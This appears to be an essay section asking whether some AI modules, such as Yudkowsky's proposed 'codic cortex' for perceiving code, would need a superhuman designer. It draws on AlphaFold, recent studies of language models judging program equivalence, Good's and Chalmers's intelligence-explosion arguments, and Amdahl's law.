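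AlphaFold learned from measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can tell the shape by reading the sequence. But there are clues to the shape in how the protein has evolved. Suppose that in most species, position 12 of a protein carries a positive charge and position 40 a negative one, and that wherever one has switched, the other has too. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would have spoiled the fit.

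DeepMind's researchers designed a network to combine such clues and trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished shapes, the network's typical error was about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of a carbon atom. That was about a third of the next-best entry's error.

| Program | What people supplied | Where the rest came from | What showed that it worked |
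|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Scoring rules and a search method | Calculation | The rules of chess |
| AlphaZero | Rules of the games, a network and a training method | Games against itself | The rules of the games |
| AlphaFold | A network designed for proteins | Measured shapes and related sequences | New laboratory measurements |

None of these programs surpassed its designers in general ability. AlphaZero can't write a chess program, and AlphaFold can't plan an experiment. Each had to beat people at only one task, while its designers needed the wider ability to find a process that would make it that good.

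A weaker version of the principle still holds. Designers need some way to tell that a result is better, even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. In chess the rules determine who has won, and in biology researchers can measure the protein in a laboratory.

### What could put a module out of reach?

Designers of vision and walking systems had working examples to study. Fukushima borrowed a structure from accounts of the cat's brain, and Honda's engineers measured people's steps. Some useful modules would have no example in nature, but people designed AlphaFold without one, since no animal predicts the shapes of proteins. The lack of an example probably makes a module slower to design, but not impossible.

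The lack of an evaluator is more serious. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Among experienced professionals, weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, but clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers do not. Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the prediction was right.

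Designers of modules depend on feedback in the same way. Suppose a government wants a module that predicts whether a new constitution will still be in force in 200 years. There are few past examples, each from different circumstances, and the designers would have to wait 200 years to test a prediction. An automatic search would have almost no data for scoring candidate modules. Sotala treats intelligence as largely the ability to learn useful predictions from little data. On that view, a more intelligent designer might still succeed, perhaps by finding a pattern in 50 constitutions that people could find only in 5,000.

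Other predictions may be impossible no matter who designs the module. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days (an illustrative rate), forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting measurements 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate. Forecasting thirty days further ahead requires measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. A more intelligent designer can't make up for measurements that nobody has taken. A module that no designer could build is not evidence that some modules need a superhuman designer.

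Modules with many interacting parts are more likely to need a designer above the human level. People see fine detail only near the centre of their view. The visual cortex would need 10,000 times as many cells to process the whole view in that much detail, according to Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Concentrating detail at the centre saves cells but distorts the brain's map of the scene. A cup off to one side produces a completely different pattern of activity from the same cup in the centre, and every later stage of processing has to allow for that. Yudkowsky thinks a programmer would struggle to keep track of all the complications. Evolution could produce the system without tracking them, because selection acts on all the parts at once.

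Training a neural network has much the same advantage. No engineer could follow how AlexNet's 60 million connections affect one another, and training the network didn't require anyone to. Learning can therefore still work on systems far too complex to engineer by hand. But it needs a score that rewards partial success, like the display that showed how many of the panel's 300 switches were correct.

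The hardest module for people to design would therefore have no natural model, score nothing until it is complete, and have too many connected parts for a person to work out. The designer would have to supply most of the information by reasoning. Suppose such a module is a 300-bit program, and each test takes a thousandth of a second.

| Bits the designer works out | Candidates left | Time to try them on 1,000 computers |
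|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 260 | 2⁴⁰ | 13 days |

In a case like this, a somewhat better designer succeeds where an ordinary one has no chance. But the ordinary designer can write down the 200 bits and leave the next ten to a colleague. A research community can build up an understanding that none of its members has, so people may be able to design a module together that none of them could design alone. Nobody has yet identified a useful module that a research community clearly couldn't design.

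### The codic cortex

The best-developed candidate is the codic cortex, which would perceive program code as the visual cortex perceives a scene. Yudkowsky listed it as the hardest of three artificial senses for an early AI, after one for billiard balls and one for a Go board. People read code by abstract reasoning, and he took the fragility of most software as a sign that they are badly suited to working with code. He thought a mind with fairly primitive general intelligence might program better than people do if it had a sense for code.

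His test case is the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Here are two programs for it:

```
fib(n):  if n < 2, return n
         otherwise return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)

fib(n):  a = 0, b = 1
         repeat n times:  a, b = b, a + b
         return a
```

The first program calls itself to find the two previous numbers, while the second counts upwards from the start. They share little text, but a codic cortex should register them as the same thing, as people recognise the same chess pawn from two angles.

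The designer of a codic cortex would have to decide which differences between programs the sense should ignore. Human colour vision is a useful example. Yudkowsky describes research by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked why people have three kinds of colour receptor. Natural surfaces reflect light in ways that vary along five to seven dimensions, so three receptors are too few to tell all surfaces apart. But natural lighting varies along only three: bright to dim, yellow sunlight to blue shade, and reddish to greenish. Three receptors are therefore just enough to compensate for changes in the light, so that an object keeps its colour. The designer of a codic cortex would have to find the ways programmers vary a program without changing the underlying method, and there may be far more than three.

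Some of those differences also matter. To find the number at n = 50, the first program calls itself about 40 billion times, while the second takes 50 steps. A sense that treated the two as identical would hide that the first is almost unusable.

The designer would also have to make the codic cortex tolerate small errors. Vision works through many layers of processing, and a slight change in a picture usually changes the result only slightly, whereas one wrong character in code can stop the whole program. Yet the codic cortex should not handle every possible program equally well. Human vision is useless on random dots because it relies on regularities in ordinary scenes, and Yudkowsky would regard a codic cortex that worked on any code as badly designed.

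In the forum discussion *sensory modality for code*, one commenter doubted that a sense for code could exist. The commenter argued that eyes can safely discard most detail because one square foot of wall is much like the next, but changing one bit can turn a program that finds prime numbers into one that doesn't. Another pointed out that many of the properties people care about in a program are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has them. The author replied that a sense needs to work only on ordinary code, just as eyes work only on ordinary scenes.

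That reply seems right, and it also limits what a superhuman designer could add. No computer program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output. No designer could therefore build a complete codic cortex, so the section's question applies only to a partial one.

### Do language models already have a sense for code?

Language models may have learned part of this sense from huge amounts of code, although nobody tells them which differences to ignore. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested this on programs that people had written for programming contests. In Python, OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini recognised 80 per cent of the pairs in which both programs solved the same problem correctly, and 93 per cent of the pairs in which one program was faulty. It did better, at 97 per cent,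 on short programs that differed by simple artificial changes. Unlike ordinary vision, it also gave different answers on different runs.

A correct answer can be a lucky guess, so other researchers have asked for proofs. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) paired 200 programs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with strange-looking programs that an automated search had found for the same number sequences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the pairs equivalent, the best of the six models tested proved three, and standard one-line proof scripts proved 21. Lin and Chen conclude that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities. But they gave the models no feedback from a proof checker and did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

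Newer models do much better when an automatic checker points out their mistakes. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to prove the equivalence of 200 pairs of programs written in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. Without feedback, the share of acceptable proofs ranged from 36 to 94 per cent across models. When they had the checker's feedback, the overall share rose from 56 to 80 per cent, and the two strongest models passed 97 per cent.

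In one pair, both programs drew a row of a fractal picture, but one reset its variables at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 had the right general idea in its informal explanation, but it wrote that the variables always matched at the top of the main loop and missed that they can differ between pixels. When it had to write a proof for the checker, it found a correct rule with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

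This is impressive, but it is closer to careful reasoning than to recognising something at a glance. The general models in Lin and Chen's test typically produced between 60,000 and 115,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, whereas people recognise a pawn immediately, without proof. Language models probably have something like a rough sense for familiar code, which they supplement with slow reasoning when the code is unfamiliar.

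*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) also describes a way to train this ability further, in which one model writes a variant of a program and another decides whether it is equivalent to the original. The system can produce its own practice material, as AlphaZero does by playing games. A codic cortex therefore has an evaluator for many ordinary programs, and human designers can improve the cortex without listing the features it should extract. AlphaZero's skill at Go also suggests that learning can supply another of Yudkowsky's three senses.

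### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument about superhuman designers in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

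His argument therefore begins with humans designing something better than themselves. If no designer could do this, the explosion could never start. Chess programs show that people can build something that surpasses them at one task, but Good's argument requires a machine that surpasses them at all intellectual tasks, including design.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three steps:

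1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops the work. The second also requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human intelligence but isn't an extendible method, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising because people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

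The third step depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over 100 times as intelligent as the original designer, but if the gains halve each time, growth soon levels off.

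Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It works for any ability, perhaps including programming, if systems with more of that ability are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. In principle the process could begin below the human level, though he considers human designers the clearest case of a suitable starting point. The first designer therefore has to be good at making designers, but not at everything. The result would matter only if abilities that people care about, such as science, improved along with the ability to make designers.

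Objectors can deny several of these claims. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible level, although Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit just recently. Greater intelligence might not make a better designer. Diminishing returns could also stop the process, and Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing comparable. But Turing also had a good education and other people's mathematics to build on, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of ability alone.

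People might also be unable to take the second step. In 2018 Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, considered whether humans are intelligent enough to build an intelligence like their own. He wrote that everyone would be astonished if a robot dolphin that living dolphins had designed and built came out of the sea. Humans might have the same limitation. Brooks offered this only as a possibility, and was inclined to think that the task is just very hard and will take a century or more.

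The dolphin comparison is weaker than it looks, because dolphins also lack hands, writing and workshops, so their level of intelligence can't be the only reason they haven't built robots. Chalmers's argument from evolution offers another reply. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so producing a mind like one's own can't require understanding it. This reply is weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck, which nobody can rule out from the single case of human intelligence.

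Brooks's threshold is about building a whole human-like mind. People could be below it and still build every module they want, just as they built speech recognisers without understanding how people converse. Good and Chalmers argue that superhuman designers are possible and would be better at design, but neither shows that any particular module needs such a designer.

### Better, faster or more numerous

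"Above the human level" can mean at least three things. Sotala explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes minds that think faster than people, large groups of minds that together outperform existing ones, and minds that are as fast as a person's but think much better.

Computers have advantages in speed and number. Yudkowsky puts the speed of a neuron at about 200 steps a second, while a chip performs billions, though a computer must use much of that speed to imitate neurons working in parallel. Even a 10 per cent advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking every year. Copying a digital mind takes little time, while Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades before starting productive work.

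More minds or faster ones may not replace better thinking. Yudkowsky remarks that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a "tremendous advantage" over six chimpanzees. No number of chimpanzees would design a speech recogniser, however fast they thought. Good made a similar distinction, crediting the computers he knew with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people with greater imagination.

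A hypothetical project shows how much each advantage can help. Suppose 400 researchers take 50 years to develop a module. That is 20,000 researcher-years, near the low end of the rough estimate for computer vision. They spend 30 of those years on work they can divide among themselves, ten on thinking that has to happen in order because each idea depends on the last, and ten waiting for experiments and data.

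| Team | Divisible work | Thinking in order | Waiting | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 times as many | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 20.3 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Both | 0.003 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Better judgement that avoids half of all the work | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The second row follows Amdahl's law, a formula for how much extra processors speed up a computer program:

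speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Here *f* is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and *n* is the factor by which the number of processors, or researchers, increases. In the example *f* is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 and *n* is 100, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.006) = 2.46. Even an unlimited number of researchers would need 20 years. The table overstates the speed-up from large teams, since it assumes that dividing the work adds no work and that identical copies don't all make the same mistake.

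Faster thinking also shortens the steps that have to happen in order, but it doesn't make a protein crystal grow sooner. The public collection of protein shapes that AlphaFold learned from opened in 1971, almost 50 years before the 2020 contest. A designer in 1971 who thought a hundred times as fast as a person would have had to wait for laboratories to measure those shapes, speed up the laboratory work or find a method that needed fewer measurements. Better judgement helps with finding such a method, which is why only the bottom row of the table reduces the waiting. Simulators can also shorten the wait, as ANYmal's did.

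Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors often take on a larger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. A large team of AI designers might likewise spend just as long on a module but try more versions, or build several modules at once.

A module that 400 people can finish in 50 years doesn't need a superhuman designer, even if a faster one could finish it in about ten. More designers or faster ones would only finish it sooner, unless the human project would take too long to be realistic. A project of 20 million researcher-years would take the same 400 people 50,000 years, so in practice it would need far more designers or much faster ones. A designer that thinks better, rather than just faster, is strictly necessary only if no number of people, given unlimited time and the tools they can build, would ever find the method.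 The codic cortex doesn't seem to be such a case, since ordinary training has already produced models that can do part of its job.
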